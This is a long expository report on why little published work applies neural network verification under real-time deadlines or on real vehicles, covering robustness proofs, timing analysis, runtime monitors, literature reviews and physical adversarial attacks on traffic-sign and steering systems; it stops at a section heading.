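# Neural network verification in real-time systems: what has been tried, and why so little is published

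## What verification proves and what a real-time system requires

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish how a neural network behaves. A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the label "pedestrian" or a steering command. A training procedure sets the function's many numerical parameters from examples. Running the network on test images shows only what it does with those images. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the output stays acceptable for every input in a given set, which may be infinite.

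Much of the interest in such proofs comes from cars, aircraft and robots, where a wrong output can kill. These machines are also real-time systems, so their outputs must be both correct and on time. Verification and real-time computing developed as separate subjects, so some of their terms need explaining first.

### Proofs about sets of inputs

Neural networks can give wrong outputs after very slight changes to their inputs, a weakness that Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, give as a reason for wanting formal guarantees. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network give a wrong output. The property that rules such changes out around one particular input is local robustness. Write f(x) for the class that a network assigns to an input x. The network is locally robust at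 x, within a distance ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote the size of the change, which in one common version is the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, each pixel can take five values. A patch of only 100 pixels then has 5^100 variants, or roughly 10^70, which is too many to test one at a time.

Local robustness requires a network's answer to stay constant around a single input x. It does not require the answer to be correct, so a network that mistakes a lorry for open sky can still be locally robust. For this reason, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states the property for a sample that the network already classifies correctly. A camera that records 30 frames per second delivers a new x every 33 milliseconds, and a proof about one frame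 does not carry over to the next.

Verifiers can also check more general specifications, each consisting of an input set and a condition on the output. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes this pair as (Φ, Ψ). The verifier must determine whether the output satisfies Ψ for every input that satisfies Φ. For a network that controls a car's brakes, Φ might be "speed between 19 and 21 metres per second, wall between 10 and 25 metres ahead" and Ψ "full braking". An input that satisfies Φ but produces an output that violates Ψ is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to refute the specification. For classifiers, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, subtract each rival class's score from the original class's score. The verifier must then prove that none of these differences is negative anywhere in the input set.

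Attacking a network takes less computation than verifying it. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's error, and moves the input back into the permitted set whenever a step takes it outside. If the attack succeeds, it has found a genuine counterexample, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, because the search checks only a few of the permitted inputs. One benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) has counterexamples deliberately planted where standard attacks have trouble finding them. Every specification in the benchmark is therefore false, so a verifier that reports one as proved probably has a bug.

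A verifier with that kind of bug is not sound. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. This report uses the definition of completeness in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), which requires a verifier to produce a proof or a counterexample for any network in a finite amount of time. Other papers define completeness differently. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every property that is true. By their definition, an attack that answers "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, even though it is not sound.

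A complete verifier finishes in finite time, but that can mean an hour or even a week, which is too long for a machine that has to act within 50 milliseconds. Verifiers therefore have a third possible output besides "proved" and "counterexample found", which *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) calls inconclusive. Stopping a sound verifier early and recording "inconclusive" preserves soundness but gives up completeness. The machine still has to act within 50 milliseconds, whether or not there is a proof.

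### Deadlines

*Real-Time Computing* (Shin and Ramanathan, 1994) describes a real-time system as one in which the correctness of a computation depends on when the result arrives as well as on its logic. The deadline is the time by which a computation must finish for its result to be usable. Periodic tasks do most of the work in such systems. They sense the state of the machine, compute a response and act. In the paper's example, antilock braking, the system reads the wheel speeds, decides whether a wheel has locked, moves the valves and starts again.

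A controller's control period is the time between two successive commands. The second recurring example is a controller that runs at 20 hertz, which gives a control period of 50 milliseconds. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) used that rate on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Designers often set the deadline equal to the period, as in *DARIS* (2025), a scheduler for neural networks on graphics processors. The network can seldom use the whole period, because reading the sensors and moving the actuators also take time. Any safety check that must finish before the command is sent has to fit into the time that remains.

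A real-time system has to meet its deadlines, which is different from being fast. Shin and Ramanathan give an example with six tasks on two processors, where one task must finish by time 16 and another by time 31. One schedule completes all six tasks by time 26 but misses the deadline at 16. Another takes until 31 and meets both deadlines. A real-time system must use the second schedule, even though the first would suit an office computer better. Similarly, a low average running time is useful in a verifier, but it doesn't limit how long the next run could take.

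How much a late answer matters depends on the application. Shin and Ramanathan call a deadline hard if missing it can be catastrophic. A deadline is firm if the late result is useless but the harm is limited, and soft if the result loses value gradually. The brake controller's 50-millisecond deadline is hard. The camera's 33-millisecond deadline is hard if the images drive the brakes, firm if a display needs only the newest frame, and soft if the labels go into an archive. Even a hard requirement can allow some missed deadlines. Florida State University's *Real Time Concepts and Terms*, a set of course notes, lists "50 milliseconds every time" as one hard constraint on a control computation and "at most one of five consecutive computations over 50 milliseconds" as another.

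To guarantee that a program will meet a hard deadline, engineers need its worst-case execution time, an upper limit on how long it can take on given hardware. When *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008) surveyed the field, the common method in industry was to run the program many times and record the longest run. This generally underestimates the worst case, because nobody knows which input is the slowest. The alternative is to analyse the code together with a model of the processor and derive a bound that can be too high but never too low. The difference resembles that between attacking a neural network, which tries only some inputs, and proving a property for all of them. Wilhelm and colleagues also judge timing tools by their soundness, the term used in verification.

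These bounds are hard to establish on modern hardware. The time for one instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the state of the processor, and on one Motorola chip, finding an instruction in fast memory could slow down the whole program. Timing is even harder to bound on graphics processors, which run many neural networks. *MultiVic* (2025), which proposes a processor with predictable timing, attributes this to the way graphics processors execute programs and to interference in shared memory.

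### A car that must stop before a wall

A neural network controller and the machine it controls form a closed loop. In a car, for example, the network's command changes the speed, which changes the next sensor reading and therefore the next command. Tran and colleagues distinguish verifying the network alone, where the specification concerns its outputs, from verifying the closed loop, where the specification concerns the machine's state. The two can give different results, because a poor command may do no harm if the next one corrects it, and a run of slightly late or weak commands can end in a crash.

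*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car driving straight at a wall. At 100 miles per hour and two feet from the wall, the car has not hit anything, but it is not safe, because safety requires that it can still stop in time. If the distance to the wall is d and the maximum braking deceleration is a, the highest safe speed is √(2ad). At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop.

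The control loop can still be unsafe if a correct output takes effect too late. At that speed, the car covers 1 metre in a control period of 50 milliseconds and about 67 centimetres between two camera frames. Suppose the sensors measure the distance to the wall as 25.5 metres and the network correctly outputs a brake command, which takes effect one period later. The car is then 24.5 metres from the wall and hits it at almost 3 metres per second.

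Real sensors also leave some uncertainty about the car's position and speed, so a safety check has to cover every state the car might be in. The reachable set contains all the states that a system can get into within a stated time. Computing it exactly is usually impossible, so tools compute a larger set that contains it; Musau and colleagues build theirs from boxes. If the larger set doesn't touch the wall, the car won't hit the wall within that time. If it does touch, the car may be in danger, or the boxes may just be too big and the alarm false. Such false alarms matter in practice. Hobbs and colleagues report a pilot's view that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch off a system that pulls fighter aircraft out of dives.

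The "stated time" is the lookahead horizon, or how far into the future the check covers. Musau and colleagues call this reachtime, and call the time the check takes to compute runtime. A check might look two seconds ahead and have 30 milliseconds in which to do it. If the horizon is too short, the warning comes too late. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, a monitor that checks only whether the car will hit a wall within one second at its present speed raises the alarm 20 metres away, when braking takes 25. The horizon can be lengthened, or the monitor can simulate the emergency manoeuvre itself, as Hobbs and colleagues describe, and require that it end in a state already known to be safe, such as standing still in front of the wall.

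The emergency manoeuvre is the core of the simplex architecture, in which a monitor hands control from an unverified controller to a simpler backup when it predicts danger. Musau and colleagues compare this design to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. In the wall example, the neural network drives and the backup only brakes. Every 50 milliseconds, the monitor computes the states the car could be in 50 milliseconds later if it followed the network's proposed command. If the car could still stop from all of them, the monitor lets the command through; otherwise the backup brakes.

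The monitor has to switch to the backup early enough to allow for the delay. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule, which is to shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and on the length of a time step. At a steady 20 metres per second, that margin is the same 1 metre as before, so the backup takes over at 26 metres. A monitor that always chose the backup would also be safe, but the car would never move, so the monitor has to interfere as little as possible while still switching in time.

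The guarantee depends on the backup, the monitor and the model of the car. It holds whatever command the network proposes, so this design requires no proof about the network.

### Three questions that papers often merge

"Applying verification to a real-time system" can refer to three quite different pieces of work.

Offline verification proves a property of the network, or of the closed loop, before deployment. The verifier can run overnight on a large machine, even if the deployed network must produce each output within 33 or 50 milliseconds. However, the specification has to anticipate the conditions the system will encounter. Robustness proofs for ten thousand stored images give no guarantee about a new camera frame, whereas a proof over a range of speeds and distances covers every moment when the car is within that range.

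Online verification runs while the system is operating, so the verifier must also meet the deadline. For the camera, this could mean proving local robustness around each new frame, thirty times a second. More often, it means computing where the car could go under the proposed command without looking inside the network, as the monitor does in the wall example. Both are called runtime verification or something similar, but only the per-frame proof is neural network verification in the strict sense. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) call it "a major challenge" to guarantee that such checks finish within a worst-case time on a small onboard computer. Some of the designs they review fall back on a stored safe command when time runs out, which is one way to handle an inconclusive verifier.

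Finally, scheduling and timing analysis can prove that the network's own computation meets its deadline. In *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems*, Blanco, Russo and colleagues (2026) use a learned scheduler to distribute the work of several networks over several chips. A fixed check examines each proposed schedule before it runs and substitutes a precomputed one if a hard deadline is at risk. Their proofs guarantee that the answers arrive on time but don't address whether they are right. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) points out that a safety-critical network needs both guarantees. A paper can accurately use the words "real-time", "neural network" and "guarantee" even if it deals with only one of them.

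The following sections examine an apparent shortage of published work on neural network verification in real-time systems. Few papers seem to test or prove robustness on a network that runs in an actual vehicle, aircraft or robot. There also seem to be few demonstrations in which a verifier has to produce its answer within a deadline of something like 33 or 50 milliseconds. Addressing one shortage would not address the other. A manufacturer could spend a month proving a property of the network in a production car without ever running a verifier under a deadline, and a laboratory could run a verifier every 50 milliseconds on a simulated cart with a network of twenty neurons.

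## What reviews of the published papers show

Several research groups have written that verifiers seldom run in real time or on real machines. These groups are usually proposing a remedy in the same paper, which gives them a reason to make the problem look large. Systematic reviews are a better check because reviewers search databases with fixed terms, discard papers by stated rules and describe the rest, so a reader can see what they counted and what they may have missed.

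### Statements that work is missing

In *Case Study*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) ran a tool that computes reachable sets while a neural network steered a simulated robot. They wrote that the use of such tools in realistic environments with machine-learning components "remains largely unexplored". They also looked at verifiers for closed loops with a neural network controller and found that most of the developers had not shown that their tools could work during operation. They name one exception, a verifier for a network that reads a laser scanner, but call its setting simplistic in terms of runtime requirements. Their own trial ran in simulation on a laptop, so it addressed running time but not use on real machines.

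Two years earlier, Musau and colleagues discussed methods for complex autonomous systems and wrote that "only a few of them can be leveraged at runtime", citing thirteen works. This claim covers all autonomous systems, including those without a neural network. Their criticism of neural network verification was that most methods cannot handle the millions or billions of parameters in the networks that real applications use.

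A 2020 survey by Tran and colleagues reported that closed-loop techniques "primarily operate offline" and could not handle systems with perception components, such as a network that interprets camera images. One method it describes was used to verify emergency braking and cruise control, with controllers of only fifty to two hundred neurons. Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University co-wrote both this survey and the paper by Musau and colleagues, so the two are not independent observations.

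Publications from 2025 and 2026 repeat parts of the complaint. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, conclude that many researchers evaluate their methods on small, specialised benchmarks and do not validate them in real-world scenarios. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe an annual comparison of closed-loop verifiers and write that reasoning about networks inside physical systems "remains a key challenge". Johnson is again a co-author. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) presents runtime monitoring as a complement to proof and uses the words "largely unexplored" for a different problem, testing networks against written requirements.

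The gap also appears to be narrowing. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor for a neural certificate, which is a network that scores how safe each state of a machine is. Proving such a certificate correct for every state in advance can be infeasible, so the monitor verifies it over a finite lookahead horizon while the machine operates. In an example with a satellite approaching another spacecraft, the monitor caught violations and added little computation. Online verification of a neural network therefore exists, though how rare it is remains unclear.

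### What the reviewers counted

Newcomb and Ochoa searched four digital libraries for papers from 2020 to mid-2025 and found 916. They kept 46 that apply formal methods to machine learning and report original experiments, and they classify seven of these, about 15%, as runtime verification.

Even that share overstates how many neural network verifiers run during operation. One of the seven papers describes a monitor for a chatbot's conversations with its users, another a monitor that checks flight plans from a collision-avoidance system, and a third a guard that replaces a learning agent's unsafe actions with safe ones. A fourth describes a method that compares activity inside the network with patterns from the training data. As Newcomb and Ochoa describe them, none of the seven methods produces a new proof for each input that the network meets a specification.

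The review provides less information on timing. It found that researchers often do not quantify time complexity, which is how the computation grows with the size of the problem. It does not report how many of the 46 papers set a deadline or used a physical machine. Only seven papers explicitly discuss their limitations, and six more do so in part.

The selection rules also shaped the result. A paper had to contain a term such as "safety-critical" together with "testing" or "traditional verification". For papers in the Springer library, the reviewers also required a term such as "formal" or "runtime" in the title, which cut the number from 705 to 135. They excluded studies of autonomous systems in general, which may have removed some trials of the simplex architecture. They also excluded cybersecurity, which perhaps removed much of the research on adversarial perturbations. The search terms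 did not include "real-time", "deadline" or "execution time", so the review was not designed to find papers about deadlines, though some could still get in through other terms.

An older review, Zhang and Li's *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), covered testing as well as proof. It narrowed 950 papers to 83, published between 2011 and 2018. Its search terms included cars, power grids and other physical systems, but again nothing related to timing. The review compared the papers with nine properties from IEC 61508-3, the software part of an international safety standard. Researchers had paid most attention to properties such as correctness and fault tolerance and little to repeatability, and no study focused on a precisely defined test configuration. Timing research needs such a configuration, because a running time means little unless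 the reader knows the processor, the network and the settings.

The evidence on whether researchers test whole systems comes from work on attacks. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2022), a review of 53 papers on the security of AI in self-driving cars, identifies a "general lack of system-level evaluation" as an especially critical gap. A weakness in one component need not make the car misbehave, since the network's next outputs may correct a single error. Likewise, a defence can improve a network's score on test images without making the car any safer, and the same objection applies to a robustness proof about a single frame.

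Research on local robustness relies heavily on small stored images. MNIST is a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square, and CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour pictures of animals and vehicles, each 32 pixels square. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, observes that most benchmarks in this field are classifiers for one of these two sets. To make a representative collection, König gathered 79 networks from earlier verification papers, of which 41 were MNIST classifiers and 38 were CIFAR-10 classifiers. König also counts 17 image networks in the benchmarks of the 2022 VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, and 15 of them classified MNIST or CIFAR pictures. These figures cover image classifiers in public repositories, so they do not measure what share of all verification papers use such data.

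Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report an annual comparison of verifiers for closed-loop systems. In 2025, five tools attempted the same 12 benchmarks as the year before, each of which describes the physical system by equations. One benchmark is an adaptive cruise control in which a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The tool must prove that for five seconds after the car ahead suddenly slows down, the gap stays larger than 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. The network receives speeds and distances directly from the equations, with no camera or radar in between. The 0.1-second control period is part of the model and does not limit how long the tool can run.

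### An example: attacks on stored images

A paper can match most of the search terms in these reviews and still involve neither a proof nor a deadline. For example, *Improving Resilience And Robustness In Artificial Intelligence Systems Through Adversarial Training* (Brunner, Reif and Rejzek, 2024) discusses safety-critical systems, mentions autonomous driving and measures computing time. Its full title ends with "and Verification", but verification there means attacking a network to expose its failures, which this report calls testing.

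The researchers compared 17 attacks on four sets of images: MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and photographs of skin lesions. For the three colour sets, they adapted three well-known image networks and used pictures 128 pixels square. For MNIST, they trained three small networks. Each attack had to fool a network on 250 randomly chosen images that the network had classified correctly, or on 100 if the attack was very slow. The researchers recorded each attack's success rate and average time per image on a Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics processor.

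The table gives some of their results for one network, EfficientNetV2, on the traffic signs. For all but the boundary attack, the size of a perturbation is its largest change to any single pixel value. The last column converts the times into camera frames at 30 frames per second.

| Attack | Share of images misclassified | Mean time per image | Equivalent in camera frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square attack | 96% | 0.31 s | 9 |
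| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 0.42 s | 13 |
| Projected gradient descent | 98% | 4.06 s | 122 |
| Auto-PGD | 99% | 6.56 s | 197 |
| Boundary attack | 98% | 26.62 s | 799 |
| HopSkipJump | 93% | 123.5 s | 3,705 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 79% | 292.6 s | 8,778 |

Across the three networks and three colour image sets, projected gradient descent took between 3.8 and 4.9 seconds per image, or 113 to 147 frames. Fewer steps would not have brought it within one frame, because the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the same kind, still took about 0.4 seconds. No attack in the study took less than 0.27 seconds on colour images. On the MNIST digits, a few attacks fit into one frame, but only the fast gradient sign method also succeeded often. It took about 0.01 seconds and fooled the networks on roughly two-thirds of the images.

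These times are not a problem for the paper's own purpose, which is to help engineers choose attacks. Brunner and colleagues recommend an attack for verification mainly if it succeeds often, and an engineer can leave a test running overnight. Speed matters more to them for adversarial training, in which a network learns from large numbers of perturbed images. The times matter only to someone who hopes to repeat the search on every frame while a car is moving. For that use, the figures are also incomplete, because they are averages and give no worst-case execution time, and a car's onboard computer may well be slower than a V100. Faster code or a newer chip would help, but projected gradient descent would have to become more than a hundred times faster, and it would still be an attack, which cannot prove that no adversarial example exists.

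The success rates also need careful interpretation. The square attack looks fast and effective in the table, but it tended to cover the picture with a single colour or invert its colours. DeepFool, also fast, hid the original image completely. The paper's recommendations exclude such methods because the results were no longer recognisable, and changes that large are not adversarial perturbations in the sense used here.

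Low success rates are harder to interpret. When the limit applied to the sum of all pixel changes instead of the largest one, projected gradient descent fooled the traffic-sign networks on only 2 or 3% of images, but that does not show that the networks are robust to such changes. The study also did not connect the networks to a vehicle, so a misread speed limit counts the same whether or not a car would have changed its speed.

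### Explanations from research habits

Testing on shared datasets is the best-documented habit. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes a standard in machine-learning research by which a network counts as robust if it still classifies a certain percentage of altered test images correctly. The paper says it is unclear how that standard applies to vision systems in actual use. Using the same images does make results easy to compare. *SoK* calls for a common platform for testing whole driving systems, because results from such tests are comparable only if everyone uses the same scenarios and measures.

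It is less certain that a lack of shared benchmarks keeps verifiers from being used on real machines. Tran and colleagues called the absence of standard models and specifications a "major limiting factor". But the comparison of closed-loop verifiers has run since 2019 and its benchmarks are still equations rather than physical systems, so sharing benchmarks has evidently not been enough to move the work onto hardware.

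Competitions may also steer researchers towards solving as many benchmark problems as possible. König criticises rankings by total score because they suggest that one verifier is best at everything. In König's own comparison, five verifiers that run on ordinary processors attempted 2,500 MNIST problems. Together they solved 1,913, but only 42 were solved by all five. König adds that competitors see the benchmarks beforehand and can tune their tools to them, and that researchers often create a benchmark solely to evaluate their own new method. This is good evidence about how the field compares verifiers, but it is conjecture that different scoring would lead more researchers to work on deadlines.

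Another possible explanation is that verification and real-time computing researchers form separate communities, though the evidence is thin. *A Literature Review on Verification and Abstraction of Neural Networks* (Kanav, Křetínský and Rieder, 2025) drew only on well-known formal verification conferences, which shows that one can review the subject without consulting real-time research. The conference papers in Newcomb and Ochoa's review came from 26 conferences, which suggests a scattered field. Yang and colleagues left using scheduling techniques from real-time systems to future work.

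However, some researchers belong to both communities. The method that Musau and colleagues used on their racing car extends work on real-time reachability that Stanley Bak, Taylor Johnson and others presented at the IEEE Real-Time Systems Symposium in 2014. Johnson also helps organise research on closed-loop verifiers. Counting how often the two fields cite each other would test the explanation better than these examples do.

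The cost of hardware trials has somewhat firmer support as an explanation. Zhang and Li report that the car industry commonly uses detailed simulation to reduce the cost of testing, and *SoK* gives the engineering effort of system-level tests as a reason to share the infrastructure. Neither review estimates what a trial costs. Cost probably explains the lack of work on full-size cars and aircraft better than the lack of any hardware trials, since Musau and colleagues ran theirs on a one-tenth-scale car with an open-source design. Expertise may be scarcer than equipment, as Newcomb and Ochoa note that combining advanced machine learning with formal methods takes great technical skill. They add that few papers discuss how to fit the methods into common software for building and deploying networks.

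Engineers may also see little need for protection against the attacks that researchers study. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues brought industry and academia together and could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients, the quantities that guide projected gradient descent. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) offers a reason for this in network security, which is that outsiders normally cannot access a deployed model's internals. Its authors have a stake in this explanation because it supports their argument that resource-intensive defences bring little benefit in that field.

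These papers contain no evidence that such reasoning influences car or aircraft makers, so its effect on verification in real-time systems is conjecture. It would also be an incomplete argument against verification, because a proof of local robustness also covers small sensor errors that occur without an attack.

All of these explanations assume that the work is missing and not merely unpublished. A literature review cannot establish which is true, because a company that verifies a network and keeps the result secret publishes no more than one that never tried. Some of the habits may also be reasonable for technical reasons. Newcomb and Ochoa put scalability and the amount of computation required first among the open problems. A researcher whose verifier needs several minutes for one small network has good reason not to try it in a moving car.

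## Adversarial perturbations outside the laboratory

A carmaker has more reason to pay for a robustness proof if small changes to camera images make cars drive incorrectly. Researchers have tested this by printing altered signs and patches and placing them in front of cameras. Many of these tests measure only the network's output, not what the vehicle does.

### From the detector to the whole vehicle

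Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested attacks meant to hide a stop sign from an object detector, a network that finds and labels the objects in an image. They filmed full-size printed signs bearing patterns from three published attacks beside a road, at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and ran four detectors on the footage. Averaged over the distances, the attacks hid the sign between 5% and 71% of the time, depending on the attack and detector.

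The researchers put these error rates into a simulated car that also had an object tracker, a planner and a controller. They ran it ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, and it stopped at the line every time.

The attacks failed because they worked at the wrong distances. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to brake. One attack hid the sign in most frames at 20 to 25 metres, but at 15 to 20 metres the detector still found it in 90% of frames. The tracker, which follows objects from one frame to the next, had registered the sign before the car had to brake. When the researchers designed a new attack that accounted for the braking distance and the rest of the driving system, the violation rate rose from zero to around 70%.

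The original result of zero may be slightly optimistic, because the simulation dropped detections at random, at the rate measured for each distance range. On a real road, misses may come in long runs, for instance while the sun glints off the sign, and a long run makes a tracker lose an object.

Steering may be easier to disturb than braking for a sign, because each wrong output moves the car a little. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes work by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane before a driver could have reacted. *Beyond Crash* (2026) reports a physical test in which researchers programmed a vehicle to drive straight ahead and showed it a series of patches on a phone screen, each meant to make it turn left, turn right or carry on. In both test environments,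 the steering followed the patches and the vehicle completed the whole sequence.

Drones that follow a person by camera have a similar weakness. In *FlyTrap* (2025), a patterned umbrella drew a quadcopter close enough to its target to be caught or to crash. The researchers also tested three commercial drones.

These results come from attacks tuned to particular systems. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing the risks of such attacks, compares published success rates and finds that digital attacks, which alter the stored data directly, succeed more often than physical ones in every field it covers.

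### Tests on commercial cars

Carmakers keep their recognition software secret, so an outsider has to design an attack against a public network and then see whether it also works on a real car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) did this with four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at NDSS, a security conference, in 2025.

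The researchers tested three published attacks, each designed against two public detectors, on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. The cars approached from about 50 metres at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. Not every car recognises both signs, so the researchers had 30 combinations to test, and they tested each three times.

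| Car | Sign | Does the car remember a sign that disappears? | Attacks that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 attacks worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks transferred to unfamiliar networks.

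The table's third column comes from a separate experiment. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. Because such a car keeps a sign in memory after a single clear view, an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once, while an attack that hides a real sign has to work throughout the approach.

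If the car's approach is divided into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, an attack that succeeds independently with probability x in each stretch will hide a real sign with probability x^m and make a false one appear with probability 1 − (1 − x)^m. If x is 0.5 and m is 5, these probabilities are 3% and 97%. An attack with a 50% success rate per frame can therefore fail almost always or succeed almost always, depending on whether it aims to hide a sign or create one. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to measurements of the three hiding attacks, each against the detector it was designed for. The success rates fell from 57% to 7%, from 87% to 45% and from 48% to 5%.

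The formula assumes the stretches are independent. If the same low sun helps an attack along the whole approach, the true chance of hiding the sign is higher than x^m. The memory also can't explain everything in the table. C1 has no such memory, yet all six attacks on it failed, and the one car the attacks did fool has the memory. Perhaps the attacks transfer badly from public networks to commercial ones.

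The low speed probably made the cars look safer than they would be on a road. At 5 miles per hour a car has 22 seconds to notice a sign 50 metres ahead, but at 30 miles per hour it has less than 4, so an attack at the higher speed has to work for much less time. The paper's estimate that its findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is generous. It counts all the sales of five brands, although the researchers tested one model from each of four and named the fifth only to hide which four they used.

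If the formula is right, false signs should be the more serious problem, and a later test supports this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes posters, 60 centimetres square, that a network classifies as a traffic sign. Only 21% of 121 survey participants thought the pictures showed a real sign. The researchers drove two commercial vehicles past the posters ten times per scenario, and the false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs.

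In tests with a separate camera at distances of up to 30 metres, a public detector recognised the false speed limit sign in at least 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. It recognised the false stop sign in 85% of frames in sun but only 48% at night. The researchers did not test whether a commercial car would brake for a false stop sign. In simulation, the car stopped for the false sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for false signs from earlier attacks, which the detector recognised only at close range.

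The same paper reports tests of several defences that detect or remove suspicious patches. One reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. With another, the detector still recognised 97% of genuine signs, but the attack worked 83% of the time.

Other researchers have altered the appearance of signs with projectors and infrared lasers. Neither of the two commercial studies covered these methods. Projected light can only add brightness to a surface, so its effect is weaker in strong daylight.

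### Incident records and surveys

Field tests show only what an attacker could do, but evidence of actual attacks might come from incident records. The best known collection is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers compile from public reports. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 1,366 incidents in it as of March 2026, drawn from 5,499 reports. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares it with eight other collections, and an updated table lists more than 1,500 entries for it by July 2026. The largest collection, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, had more than 16,600.

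These totals are a poor guide to how common adversarial perturbations are, because the databases also cover harms such as discrimination and misinformation, as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes of the AI Incident Database. None of these studies counts the entries that involve a crafted change to a vehicle's camera image. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) looked only at security and combined earlier reports with newly collected ones into a database of 32 incidents. They write that the already public incidents lacked crucial information about the company and its system, which made the attackers' motives hard to investigate.

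*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines cases listed as real-world attacks, mainly from a list kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. It concludes that these cases often don't meet the basic requirement that someone outside academia meant to cause harm. In some, academics had attacked a working product to show that it was possible.

Surveys can reveal incidents that never became public. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. About 17% said that someone had circumvented one of their systems, but most of the incidents they described were either something else, such as a data breach, or too vague to classify. Only three described an altered input that misled a trained model. In one case, job applicants gamed a recruitment system. In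 the other two, image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles led to dangerous path planning, but both respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

The survey therefore contains no clear attack on a vehicle, but it was unlikely to find one. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online groups for machine-learning practitioners. The largest groups of respondents worked in healthcare (13%) and IT security (11%), and one person refused to take part because of confidentiality.

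Respondents who considered such attacks irrelevant most often said that an outsider could not reach the input data. That argument is weak for a camera pointed at a public road, because outsiders can change what it records. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reported earlier interviews with 28 organisations, in which physical adversarial examples interested people but did not rank high among their concerns.

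The absence of recorded attacks on vehicles is weak evidence that none has happened. According to Bieringer and colleagues, most databases rely on media articles rather than reports from the affected organisations, so they miss incidents that journalists don't cover. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among the main limitations of research based on recorded incidents.

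Crashes that do make the news are hard to diagnose. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues write that reports of crashes involving the same vehicle model often lack the technical details needed to distinguish them. An editor may be unable to tell whether a car braked for no reason or misread a sign, let alone whether the sign had a patch on it. The database also requires harm or near harm, so it excludes misread signs that led to neither.

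Suppose, for illustration, that each successful attack had a 2% chance of being recorded in a database with its cause correctly identified. The chance that none of 30 attacks would be recorded this way is then about 55% (0.98^30 ≈ 0.55). It is also plausible that such attacks are truly rare, since criminals usually have easier methods. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that the most practical attacks are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

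### What a proof about pixels covers

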